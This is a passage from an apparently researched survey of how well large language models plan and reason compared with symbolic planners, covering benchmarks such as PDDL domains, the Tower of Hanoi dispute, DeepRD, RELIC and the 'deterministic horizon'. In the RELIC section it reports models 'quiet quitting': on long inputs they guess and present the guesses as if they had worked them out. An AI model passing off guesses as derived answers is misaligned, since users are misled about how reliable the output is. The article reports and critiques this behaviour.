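Random names don't always hide what a problem is about. In its reasoning, Gemini often identified the original domain from the structure of the rules, for example recognizing Sokoban because an agent pushes boxes around a grid. It did this consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so it might have used strategies learned in training for those domains. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

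The total fell by seven problems in each group, from 141 to 134 in the four unrecognized domains and from 104 to 97 in the recognized ones. If recognition explained the good results, we would expect a much larger drop in the unrecognized domains, so this is good evidence that Gemini can work from the rules themselves. It isn't conclusive, because Google shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning, as Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. Gemini could have recognized a domain without the summary mentioning it.

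#### Long plans and their cost

Many of the valid plans had hundreds of steps. The longest, which GPT-5 produced for a Miconic problem, had 1,729. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a plan that long would succeed only about 18% of the time. GPT-5's error rate per step must therefore be very low, even allowing for this plan being the longest success among many attempts.

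A problem that needs a long plan can still be easy. If an elevator can stop at every floor and carry everyone who gets on, the plan may be long, but finding it takes hardly any search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often followed a routine of first putting every block on the table. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push into a corner can make the goal unreachable. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Irreversible moves cannot be the only difficulty, because Gemini was even further behind Scorpion Maidu in Rovers.

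The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved problems within seconds. The limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory applied only to them. DeepSeek R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory, and Corrêa and colleagues say that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy. On problems with random names, Gemini wrote much longer reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it might have solved a few more with a higher limit.

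### Plans that fail at the first action

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, reach a much more negative conclusion. The study's latest results come from plans that eight models generated between June and September 2026. In 58.3% of the invalid plans, the first action was illegal. On average, a plan had 3.55 actions that could be carried out before an error or the end of the plan, while an optimal plan had 9.47 actions. Armony and colleagues found "no clear evidence of logical derivation or state-tracking" in how the models generated plans.

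In one example with three blocks, c is on a, b is on the table, and the goal is to put b on c. Picking up b and stacking it on c is enough. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, began by picking up c from the table, although c was on a. Two actions later, it stacked b on c without picking up b first.

This result seems to conflict with plans of more than a thousand valid steps, mostly because of which models and prompts the averages include. Four of the eight models were small open ones with 8 to 26 billion parameters, and across all the tests they solved 5% to 11% of the problems for which they produced a plan. The four larger models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, solved 41% to 54%.

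The averages also leave out 5,479 of the 16,000 expected plans, about a third, because the model produced nothing, ran out of time or wrote something the program could not read as a plan. The reported success rates are too high if many of these were failures of reasoning, but these failures reveal little about planning ability if they were mostly caused by formatting problems or tight limits. For one type of prompt, the open models could use at most 4,096 tokens for reasoning and 1,024 for the answer.

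#### The same problems in different words

The prompt made an even larger difference. Each problem appeared in four forms: in PDDL with one solved example, and in English with one solved example, with an example that tracked the state after each action, or with no example. Across all models, success ranged from 58% with PDDL to 16% with English and no example. The table shows results for three of the larger models when the prompt included a solved example without state tracking.

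| Problems | GPT 6 Sol, PDDL | GPT 6 Sol, English | Gemini 3.1 Pro, PDDL | Gemini 3.1 Pro, English | Claude Opus 4.8, PDDL | Claude Opus 4.8, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, three blocks | 100% | 100% | 28% | 34% | 99% | 100% |
| Blocksworld, more blocks | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Elevator | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 65% | 87% |
| Logistics | about 98% | at most 2% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
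| Satellite | 100% | 34% | 99% | 15% | 81% | 33% |

The GPT 6 Sol figures for Logistics are estimates based on its average over the four kinds of prompt.

GPT 6 Sol solved at least 96% of the problems in every set when given PDDL prompts, which Corrêa and colleagues also used. The two studies therefore agree fairly well when the models and prompts are similar. Gemini's higher percentages here are unsurprising because the problems are far smaller.

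The zero scores on larger Blocksworld problems in English probably come from a fault in the prompts, the extraction of plans or the grading, rather than from failures of planning. All three models scored zero when the example showed only a plan, but between 90% and 100% when it also tracked the state. A worked example of state tracking might help a model, but it is unlikely to produce so large a gain in three strong models that can also do the task in PDDL. The three models also got identical values on all twelve measures reported for the zero-scoring prompt, including an average of 12.85 edits to turn each plan into a correct one. Three independent systems would be very unlikely to fail in exactly the same way.

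Missing rules are an unlikely explanation in Blocksworld, because PlanBench's English prompt states them and the models did well on the three-block problems. When the researchers ran an earlier version of the test in 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 91% of the three-block and Logistics problems, averaged over all the prompts. The newer GPT 6 Sol averaged 25% on Logistics in 2026. This gap is more plausibly due to a change in the test than to the newer model having lost the ability.

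With no example, the three models solved at most 6% of the Elevator problems, although most of their plans were legal. One solved example raised their scores to between 87% and 100%. The example may have supplied a rule or a detail of the goal that the English description in the prompt left out or did not make clear.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's low scores on the three-block problems have a different pattern. With the English prompt in the table, most of its plans stopped too early, though every action was legal and matched the action at the same position in the reference plan. It solved every larger Blocksworld problem in PDDL, so its answers to the three-block problems may have been cut short, or the program may have extracted only part of them.

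Prompts also affect older models, though not all in the same way. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) covered 1,800 attempts by four models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an explicit plan raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points for three of them. For the fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, no prompting strategy did better than a direct request.

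#### Evidence for and against state tracking

The doubts about state tracking seem justified for the small models, but the pooled averages obscure strong evidence that the larger ones can track state. GPT 6 Sol produced valid plans for every Blocksworld problem in PDDL, where whether an action is legal depends on what earlier actions have moved. A model could in principle produce these plans with a memorized routine, but even then it would have to keep track of where each block is.

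Armony and colleagues also tested whether models were adapting plans they had seen before. They tried to repair invalid plans by moving actions from the beginning to the end and by consistently swapping the names of objects. If a model had copied the right plan with the wrong names, swapping the names would fix it. On problems that needed two actions, the repairs improved the 2025 models' success rate by 27.6%, but the 2026 models' by only 11.1%. On problems that needed six actions, the improvement fell from 13.5% to zero between the two years. Copying with the wrong names therefore explains fewer of the newer models' errors, which weakens the case that they plan by adapting old answers.

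The study's more modest conclusion, that language models are less reliable than conventional planners, still holds for this set of problems. The planner found an optimal plan for every problem. Even with PDDL, GPT 6 Sol missed 4% of the Elevator problems.

### Legal steps and reachable goals

In the Satellite problems, every step was legal in 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans, but only 39% of its plans reached the goal. With PDDL prompts it solved 100% of the problems, so the gap came from the English versions.

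In smaller models, the difference between making legal moves and judging what is reachable seems more fundamental. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on the ACPBench Hard questions, then used statistical models to see whether a single planning ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers.

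Two abilities better explained performance on planning problems: judging whether an action is legal and what it changes, and working out what can be reached and which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. Strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second.

The researchers also gave the models files in which to record states to explore, states already visited and dead ends, much as a search program does. Seven of the eight models that could use this setup were no more accurate overall than they were with ordinary written reasoning. The models may have had trouble with the search or with the file tools. None of them was a leading commercial model, so the result does not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT 6 Sol has the same weakness.

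A model that applies rules accurately but cannot search for a goal could still get a high coverage score in Blocksworld, where choosing a poor direction does little harm, but Sokoban requires both abilities.

### Finding the shortest plan

Even in Blocksworld, the choice of moves matters if the plan must be optimal. Corrêa and colleagues did not test optimal planning, but they say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in it. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report that Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans in problems where conventional planners failed.

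They designed most of their problems so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. Each stack contains at most one block that the goal mentions, called a target. Every block above a target costs two actions to move onto the table, and each target after the lowest costs two more to pick up and stack. If d(b) is the number of blocks above target b, and there are k targets, the shortest plan has

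2 × (the sum of d(b) over all targets) + 2(k − 1)

actions. In one problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

Gemini found optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 targets. LAMA had serious difficulty at about 25 targets, and an optimal planner, A* with the LM-Cut heuristic, solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit. The paper says that the model tracks the optimal length "with near-perfect precision", but its own figures do not support such a strong claim. When the researchers increased the number of targets, Gemini found a valid plan for about 58% of the problems and an optimal one for only 21%, so only about a third of its valid plans were optimal.

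The comparison is also less favourable to the model than it looks. In these problems, uncovering each target and then stacking the targets in order gives the shortest plan, so a short program written for the purpose could solve them all almost instantly. LAMA and A* are general planners that have to find this solution by search, and their 60-second limit is much shorter than the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed.

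When the researchers put two targets in each stack, the simple routine was no longer the best one. Gemini still found valid plans about 58% of the time, but it solved only 10% of the problems optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than optimal. In its successful answers, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the optimal plan, regardless of the problem's size. This steady rate is more consistent with following a routine than with comparing many alternatives.

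Gemini solved problems that general planners failed to solve by recognizing that a routine fit them. But this skill does not guarantee an optimal plan. When A* with LM-Cut finishes, it guarantees that no shorter plan exists. A validator cannot guarantee this for a language model's plan because it checks only the plan it receives.

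## How accuracy changes as problems get deeper

If a reasoner gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. The chance falls to 50% at n = ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no error |
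|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but it makes the chain of steps the model can feasibly complete ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

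### When errors do not simply add up

The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the chain, which is not true of a model that checks its work. If a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and a 100-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time. The chance of repair also depends on the rules. When rules only add facts, a reasoner that overlooks a conclusion can still derive it later, although a false fact stays in the set of facts and may trigger further rules. When rules consume facts, one wrong state usually makes the later states wrong too.

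Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long task along with all the knowledge and the plan needed to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when their context already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a similar pattern in written reasoning, where the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Some of that difference may come from hard problems that cause several errors each.

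Voting can also make long chains more accurate than the formula predicts. Suppose a program asks a model three times for each step and takes the majority answer. If each attempt is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong at most 0.03% of the time, and a 100-step chain succeeds about 97% of the time. Voting does not help if all three attempts make the same mistake.

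### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles passed a certain size. They tested several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi attracted the most attention. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

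Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon solved nothing. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

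Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiments had measured answer length more than reasoning quality. At about 10 tokens per move, the full list of moves for 13 disks would not fit into 64,000 tokens. Some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. The table shows the length of the list for each number of disks and the chance of a perfect solution if a model has a 99.33% chance of getting each move right.

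| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no error at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | about 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | about 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | about 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | about 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 81,910 | practically none |

The token limit cannot explain failures at eight disks. In a first draft, Lawsen put the limit at six or seven disks, assuming that models rewrite the whole list at every step. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that models fail well before they reach the limit and suggests that they end their answers early. Shojaee and colleagues reply in a later version of their paper that the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

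However, a collapse like this can happen without a fundamental barrier. Each added disk doubles the length of the solution, so even a constant error rate per move makes accuracy fall sharply as disks are added. DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and essentially none with nine disks. A constant accuracy of 99.33% per move would give a success rate of 18.2% for eight disks and about 3% for nine. The researchers analysed 25 answers for each size, so a model with a 3% chance of success would often have no successes at all.

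A constant error rate per move does not fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If every move carried the same risk, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both puzzles. Lawsen also objects to any argument that errors compound, because he says such arguments assume that models cannot recognize their limitations and adapt.

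Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues respond that programs for well-known puzzles like this probably appear in the training data, and that writing one does not test whether a model can carry out the steps. Both are right, but they are describing different abilities. The models evidently knew the method but failed when they had to apply it hundreds of times.

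#### Crossing the river

In another puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With two pairs and a boat for two, the second pair crosses first and the second agent rows back. Both agents then cross, the first agent returns, and the first pair crosses together. Someone has to row back after every crossing but the last, so a solver cannot leave everyone who crosses on the far side.

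Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted models as failing these cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and say their conclusion stands because most models failed with three pairs. The three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made a mistake after about four.

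Output limits and accumulated mistakes don't explain such an early failure well. The puzzle is also small. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible arrangements for n pairs as 2²ⁿ⁺¹, since each person and the boat can be on either bank. For three pairs that is 128 arrangements, many of them unsafe, and a search program could examine them all almost instantly. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles, and they use it only to compare sizes of the same puzzle.

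#### A million moves without an error

A system called MAKER later solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, according to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). To have even a 50% chance of doing this, a system must average less than one mistake per 1.5 million moves. MAKER did this by splitting the task into single steps and having language models vote on each one. After three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially. A few steps needed far more votes than the rest, which suggests that the errors were not fully independent.

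The result shows that a system built from language models can carry out a very long procedure. But the reliability comes from the whole system, including the program that divides the work and counts the votes. The Tower of Hanoi also requires no search, because a simple method determines every move. Voting on single steps would not by itself identify which of several legal moves leads to a distant goal.

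### How far ahead a model can look

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* introduced DeepRD, a set of 2,220 problems designed partly to avoid the objections to the Apple study. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted problems that could grow much harder without requiring an exponentially long answer. They based the problems on routes through graphs and varied the lookahead, a measure of difficulty that Saparov and colleagues had used with small transformers.

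In one example, the task is to get from 5 to 6 using five links: 2 → 3, 4 → 1, 3 → 6, 5 → 4 and 5 → 3. The first round of breadth-first search finds that 5 leads to 4 and 3. The second finds that 4 leads to 1 and that 3 leads to 6, the goal. It takes both rounds to identify 3 as the correct next step, so the lookahead is 2. If 5 had led only to 3, the lookahead would have been 1 however far away the goal was, because there would have been no choice to make.

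The researchers also turned each graph into a set of rules with invented words. In one example, anyone who is "inesam" is both "appddi" and "imuack", and anyone who is "imuack" is "detmi". The model is told that Fae is inesam and must give only the next step in a proof that she is detmi. The correct answer is that she is imuack. In the graph version, the model must give the whole route.

#### Easy problems in a hard benchmark

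On the hard part of an older benchmark, NLGraph, o3-mini found a correct route 99% of the time and DeepSeek R1 96%. The non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored 75% and 79%. Routes in these graphs were short, even though the graphs had at least 26 points, because each pair of points had at least a 30% chance of a link. In random graphs with N points and link probability p, the average route length is about (ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 0.5. For N = 26 and p = 0.3 this is 1.8, and lookahead can't exceed the length of the route. A nearly perfect score on NLGraph is therefore weak evidence that a model can search further ahead.

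DeepRD's graphs have lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the starting point, with ten graphs for each combination. All the models did well on small lookaheads, but their accuracy then dropped abruptly, eventually to zero. The drop came later for the reasoning models, typically at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and earlier when there were more branches. The full o3 model, which the researchers could afford to run only on part of the set, scored 10% at lookaheads of 300 and 512 with two branches, and zero with more branches.

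In the version with rules, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed much earlier, at lookaheads of roughly 16 to 32. It did not always fall to zero, because choosing at random between two possible next steps is right half the time. On the hardest of these problems, GPT-4o was about as accurate as random guessing, even though it appeared to do best. It wrote fewer than ten tokens on average.

#### What goes wrong in long graphs

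As lookahead grows, a model also has to find each link in a longer list. A graph with a lookahead of 100 and 16 branches has at least 1,600 links, all listed in random order. The researchers partly separated this difficulty from that of searching by testing chains, which require no search because every point leads to just one other. Models did better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but they still failed when the chains were long. When the links appeared in the order of the route, all the models were almost perfect.

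This suggests that a large part of the problem was finding the right rule, the step in forward chaining where a program looks for a rule whose condition holds. DeepSeek R1's reasoning supports this reading. Rameshkumar and colleagues examined 20 cases with a lookahead of at least 300 in which R1 wrongly concluded that no route existed. In 15 it overlooked a necessary link it had mentioned earlier, and in five it missed one of the branches at the start. It invented a link in only two. After the omission, it usually followed the wrong branch correctly to its end, so most of its written steps were sound but the search was incomplete.

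In 20 other cases, R1 gave a route that did not exist. In 16 of them, it had made up a link, often in place of a real link it had missed.

The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits, and they wrote less on the largest problems than on medium ones. Rameshkumar and colleagues take this as evidence against Lawsen's explanation. It does show that the limits rarely cut answers off, but it doesn't explain why the models stopped early.

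Most problems in practice may be well within the range where these models succeed. In a large knowledge graph and a collection of 24 other datasets, about 99% of problems had a lookahead of 100 or less. For mathematical proofs, the researchers counted lines instead, and half the proofs in their collection had at least 16. Line counts are a weaker basis for comparison, because a long proof may not require a difficult choice at every line.

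### Judging strings by a grammar

Every rule in DeepRD has a single condition. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to chaining rules with several conditions. A model receives a grammar and a string of symbols and has to decide whether the grammar can generate the string. In a small example, an S can be an A followed by a B, an A can be a C followed by a D, and a B can be an E followed by an F. The symbol t43 counts as a C, t51 as a D, t66 as an E and t72 as an F.

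Forward chaining can answer the question if the rules run backwards, from the parts to the whole. In the string t43 t51 t66 t72, the first two symbols make an A and the last two make a B. Together these make an S that covers the whole string, so the answer is yes. If the first two symbols are swapped, the string starts with a D followed by a C. No rule combines them in that order, so an S cannot cover the string and the answer is no.

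The benchmark has 200 random grammars, with up to 500 rules that combine two parts, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Petty and colleagues tested eight models on it in April and May 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4%, GPT-4.1 mini 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%. The other five scored between 48% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all fell to about chance as the grammars approached 500 rules. Accuracy also dropped quickly for strings longer than about 5 to 15 symbols.

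The amount of work helps explain this. The standard method takes time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so going from 10 symbols to 50 multiplies the work by 125. Written reasoning would have to grow accordingly, but the models' token use peaked on fairly short strings, at around a tenth of the limit, and then declined.

Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify each answer from the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible. The models mostly tried to derive short strings from the rules, but on longer ones they turned to guesses based on features such as the string's length. One model correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked a symbol that does not appear in the grammar.

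Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting" and infer that o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning is hidden, do the same. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the models' token use shows that they did not carry out the full method on long strings, but not what they did instead. A short argument can sometimes be valid, for example if no two neighbouring symbols can combine. But if the models had mostly relied on valid shortcuts, their accuracy would not have fallen to chance. The main danger for users is that the models present guesses in the same form as answers they have worked out.

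Training two small Gemma models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, on examples from the benchmark made no significant difference. The examples contained only the correct yes or no, with no derivations, so this does not show that training on written steps would fail.

### The deterministic horizon

Guo and colleagues make the strongest claim about depth. In their main test, a model has to rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. To turn 3 1 4 2 5 into 1 2 3 4 5, for example, it can swap 3 and 1, then 4 and 2, then 3 and 2. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, which equals the number of pairs in the wrong order. The example has a depth of three because those three pairs are the only ones in the wrong order.

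Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always reduces this number by one, so a model can swap any such pair at each step and still reach the target in the fewest moves. The test therefore requires little search and mostly measures how well the model keeps track of a changing state.

The researchers tested twelve models on 5,000 puzzles with depths from 1 to 60. They prompted the models to write down the row after each swap and counted any sequence that produced the target as correct. In a separate condition, the models could call an exact solver. The "horizon" is the depth at which a model's unaided accuracy falls to 50%. The table shows eight of the models.

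| Model | Unaided, beyond depth 20 | With a solver, beyond depth 20 | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2% | 76.1% | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 78.3% | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6% | 85.2% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 89.7% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 93.6% | 27 |
| o3 | 38.4% | 92.8% | 29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.7% | 93.1% | 29 |
| o3-mini | 42.1% | 94.2% | 31 |

Across all twelve, accuracy beyond depth 20 was 17% to 42% unaided and 76% to 94% with the solver. The horizons ranged from 19 to 31. Without help, GPT-4o solved 87.5% of the puzzles up to depth 10, 43% of those at depths 21 to 30, and 6.6% of those beyond depth 50.

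The horizon is only a rough summary of a model's ability. Llama 3.3 70B has a horizon six steps beyond GPT-4o's but solved fewer of the puzzles deeper than 20. These results are consistent only if Llama's accuracy falls very steeply after a depth of 28.

#### The formula for GPT-4o

Guo and colleagues describe the decline with an error rate that grows along the chain. At step d it is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L,

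where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, and γ and L together determine how fast it grows. For GPT-4o they use ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L = 150, so ε(d) = 0.02 + 0.001d. The rate is about 2% at first and reaches 4% at step 20. Adding it up over d steps gives approximately 0.02d + 0.0005d², and the chance of a chain without errors is at most

e^−(0.02d + 0.0005d²).

This equals one half when 0.0005d² + 0.02d = ln 2, or about 0.693. Solving for d gives

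d = (−0.02 + √(0.0004 + 0.001386)) / 0.001 ≈ 22.3.

If the error rate had stayed at 2%, the answer would have been about 35. The formula gives only 2.4 steps for a 95% chance of success.

At depth 30 the formula gives 35%, and GPT-4o scored 34%. The researchers chose the parameters to fit these results, so the agreement is not an independent test. The data do fit a growing error rate better than a constant one. One complication is that deeper puzzles also tend to have more items, since a row of eight never needs more than 28 swaps. But GPT-4o's horizon was similar, at 21 and 23, in two other tasks whose length the researchers could vary without changing the size of the state.

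### Is there an architectural ceiling?

Guo and colleagues attribute the horizon to the way transformers use attention to look up earlier text. They argue that as the chain grows, attention spreads over more tokens, so the model recovers the current state less accurately. If they are right, neither better training nor more reasoning would extend the horizon much.

The researchers' calculations only partly support this explanation. They estimate that a layer's attention could distinguish far more states than the task requires, with about 18,000 bits of information available and only 44 needed for a row of 16 items. They therefore attribute the errors to a gradual loss of precision at each step. They found that attention becomes more spread out along the chain, and that accuracy is lower when it does. But attention spread and accuracy both change with depth, so one need not cause the other,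 and the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the formula requires. The researchers attribute the rest to weaker attention to key tokens, which they did not measure.

The horizon also reportedly grows with the square root of a network's width. This finding is based on four models, two with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two with 70 or 72 billion. A formula that uses the number of parameters instead of width fits equally well.

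Their most direct evidence comes from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 optimal solutions with every state written out. Accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points on puzzles up to depth 10, but by only 0.9 points beyond depth 20. Other kinds of training may do much better. Li and colleagues' smaller Qwen3 model, for example, learned to search almost without error on new problems of the same kind after training on complete written searches. The tasks differ, but this result makes it hard to treat one unsuccessful training run as evidence of a limit on all transformers.

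The amount of reasoning may matter too. Prompting the models to reason longer raised their scores by about one percentage point, but that doesn't show what a higher reasoning setting would do. The researchers ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort and describe the reasoning models' horizons as lower bounds. They also capped visible answers at 8,192 tokens. The cap probably had little effect, since only 12 of 2,880 sampled failures were cut off by it or by a timeout, but the researchers did not record how often answers reached the cap overall.

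The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025, and DeepRD and RELIC tested only models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. These thresholds were measured on those models, so finding where accuracy starts to fall for the models of late 2026 would require new tests.

More recent models already produce valid plans far longer than 31 steps. If a model had a 50% chance of completing 31 steps without a mistake and its error rate per step never grew, it would complete 300 steps about once in 800 attempts. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given one attempt at each planning problem, produced many valid plans with hundreds of steps. These problems often allow a repetitive routine in which each action changes only a few facts, but so does sorting a row by swapping neighbours, where each swap moves only two items. If attention limits how many steps a model can track a state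 for, that limit must be much higher than 31 for at least some transformers and some tasks.

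## Telling rule-following from pattern matching

A model can give the right answer without applying the rules. In an example from *LogicAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the premises are that either it is raining or Tom will play football, that rain would make the floor wet, and that the floor is dry. It follows that Tom will play football, but a model could give the same answer just because dry floors and football appear together in its training text.

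Testing for "pattern matching" requires a narrower definition of it. A model follows rules to the extent that its answers depend on the facts and rules in the prompt, regardless of how they are presented, and matches patterns to the extent that they depend on something else that usually accompanies the right answer. Examples include familiar content (what the words mean or what is true in the world), a surface statistic such as the number of rules, or a remembered solution to a similar problem. The two explanations predict different results when a researcher changes one feature of a problem.

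| Change to the problem | Prediction if the model follows the rules | Prediction if it relies on a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Replace names with random strings | Same answer | Worse, if it used the words' meanings |
| Make the rules contradict common knowledge | Answer follows the rules | Answer follows common knowledge |
| Shuffle or reword the rules | Same answer | Worse, if it used order or phrasing |
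| Add irrelevant rules | Same answer | Worse, if it used word overlap or rule counts |
| Change one necessary rule | New answer | Old answer |
| Generate a new problem of equal difficulty | Same accuracy | Worse, if it remembered solutions |

A single high score is consistent with both rule-following and pattern matching. So is a single failure, because a model that follows the rules can still make an occasional mistake. A model may also do both, for instance by applying rules to short problems and guessing on long ones.

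### Names without meanings

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked models true-or-false questions about family trees in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*. The prompt gave basic facts, such as who was whose parent, and rules for working out other relations. In one version, codes such as "r1" replaced words such as "parent". Another version swapped the family words, so that a rule about parents and mothers became one about brothers and sisters. Guessing would score about 50%.

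| Version | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words, with rules | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary words, without rules | 70.1% | 90.4% |
| Codes, with rules | 53.7% | 67.6% |
| Swapped words, with rules | 48.9% | 73.4% |

GPT-4 did just as well without the rules, so its 90% score is no evidence that it used them. It had already learned in training what words like "mother" and "aunt" mean. Replacing these words with codes removes that help, so the score of 67.6% is a better measure of what GPT-4 could do with the rules alone.

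The drop does not show that the models were unable to handle symbols. ProofWriter problems use sentences like "The squirrel needs the dog", which common knowledge does not help to solve. On one-step questions from this set, ChatGPT scored 69.0% with words and 69.1% with codes. The family-tree problems also varied in format, because Tang and colleagues reported the better result for each version, whether it came from English or logical notation.

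Some newer models depend much less on names, including GPT-5 in Roy and colleagues' test and Gemini 3.1 Pro in planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to names in Świechowski and colleagues' game tests. Replacing them with numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2") lowered its exact score by 8.9 percentage points after one move and 18.1 points after ten.

Between the first move and the tenth, Gemini's score fell by an average of about 2.3% per move with the original names and 4.3% with placeholders. We would expect the gap to widen like this if the model works through the game move by move and unfamiliar names make an error slightly more likely at each move. A partial drop after renaming therefore shows that meaningful names help the model, but it is compatible with real multi-step inference.

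Invented terms can still give clues to their meaning. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described the order of a group of people one pair at a time and asked about the two at the ends. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% when the relation was "more zorbic than", which is recognizably a comparison. It scored 54.6% on reworded problems that used "vorpward of" and "morpward of", although the prompt explained that the two were opposites.

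Careless renaming can also change the correct answer. In an example from *LGMT* (2026), "My car has four wheels" implies "I own a car", but the conclusion no longer follows if "vehicle" replaces "car" in the premise. Consistently replacing every name with a meaningless string avoids this problem.

### Rules that contradict common knowledge

Removing meaning from a problem prevents a model from using common knowledge as a clue, while a rule that contradicts common knowledge makes that clue misleading. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, 2025) tested 11 models on six sets of reasoning problems and found that accuracy was 14% lower on average when the premises conflicted with the models' knowledge. It helped to prompt the models to point out the conflict before reasoning.

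*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) separated the two influences more carefully, using valid and invalid syllogisms whose conclusions were either true or false in the real world. For example, "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid (assuming that canines exist), but its conclusion is false.

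| Argument | Conclusion in the real world | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% |
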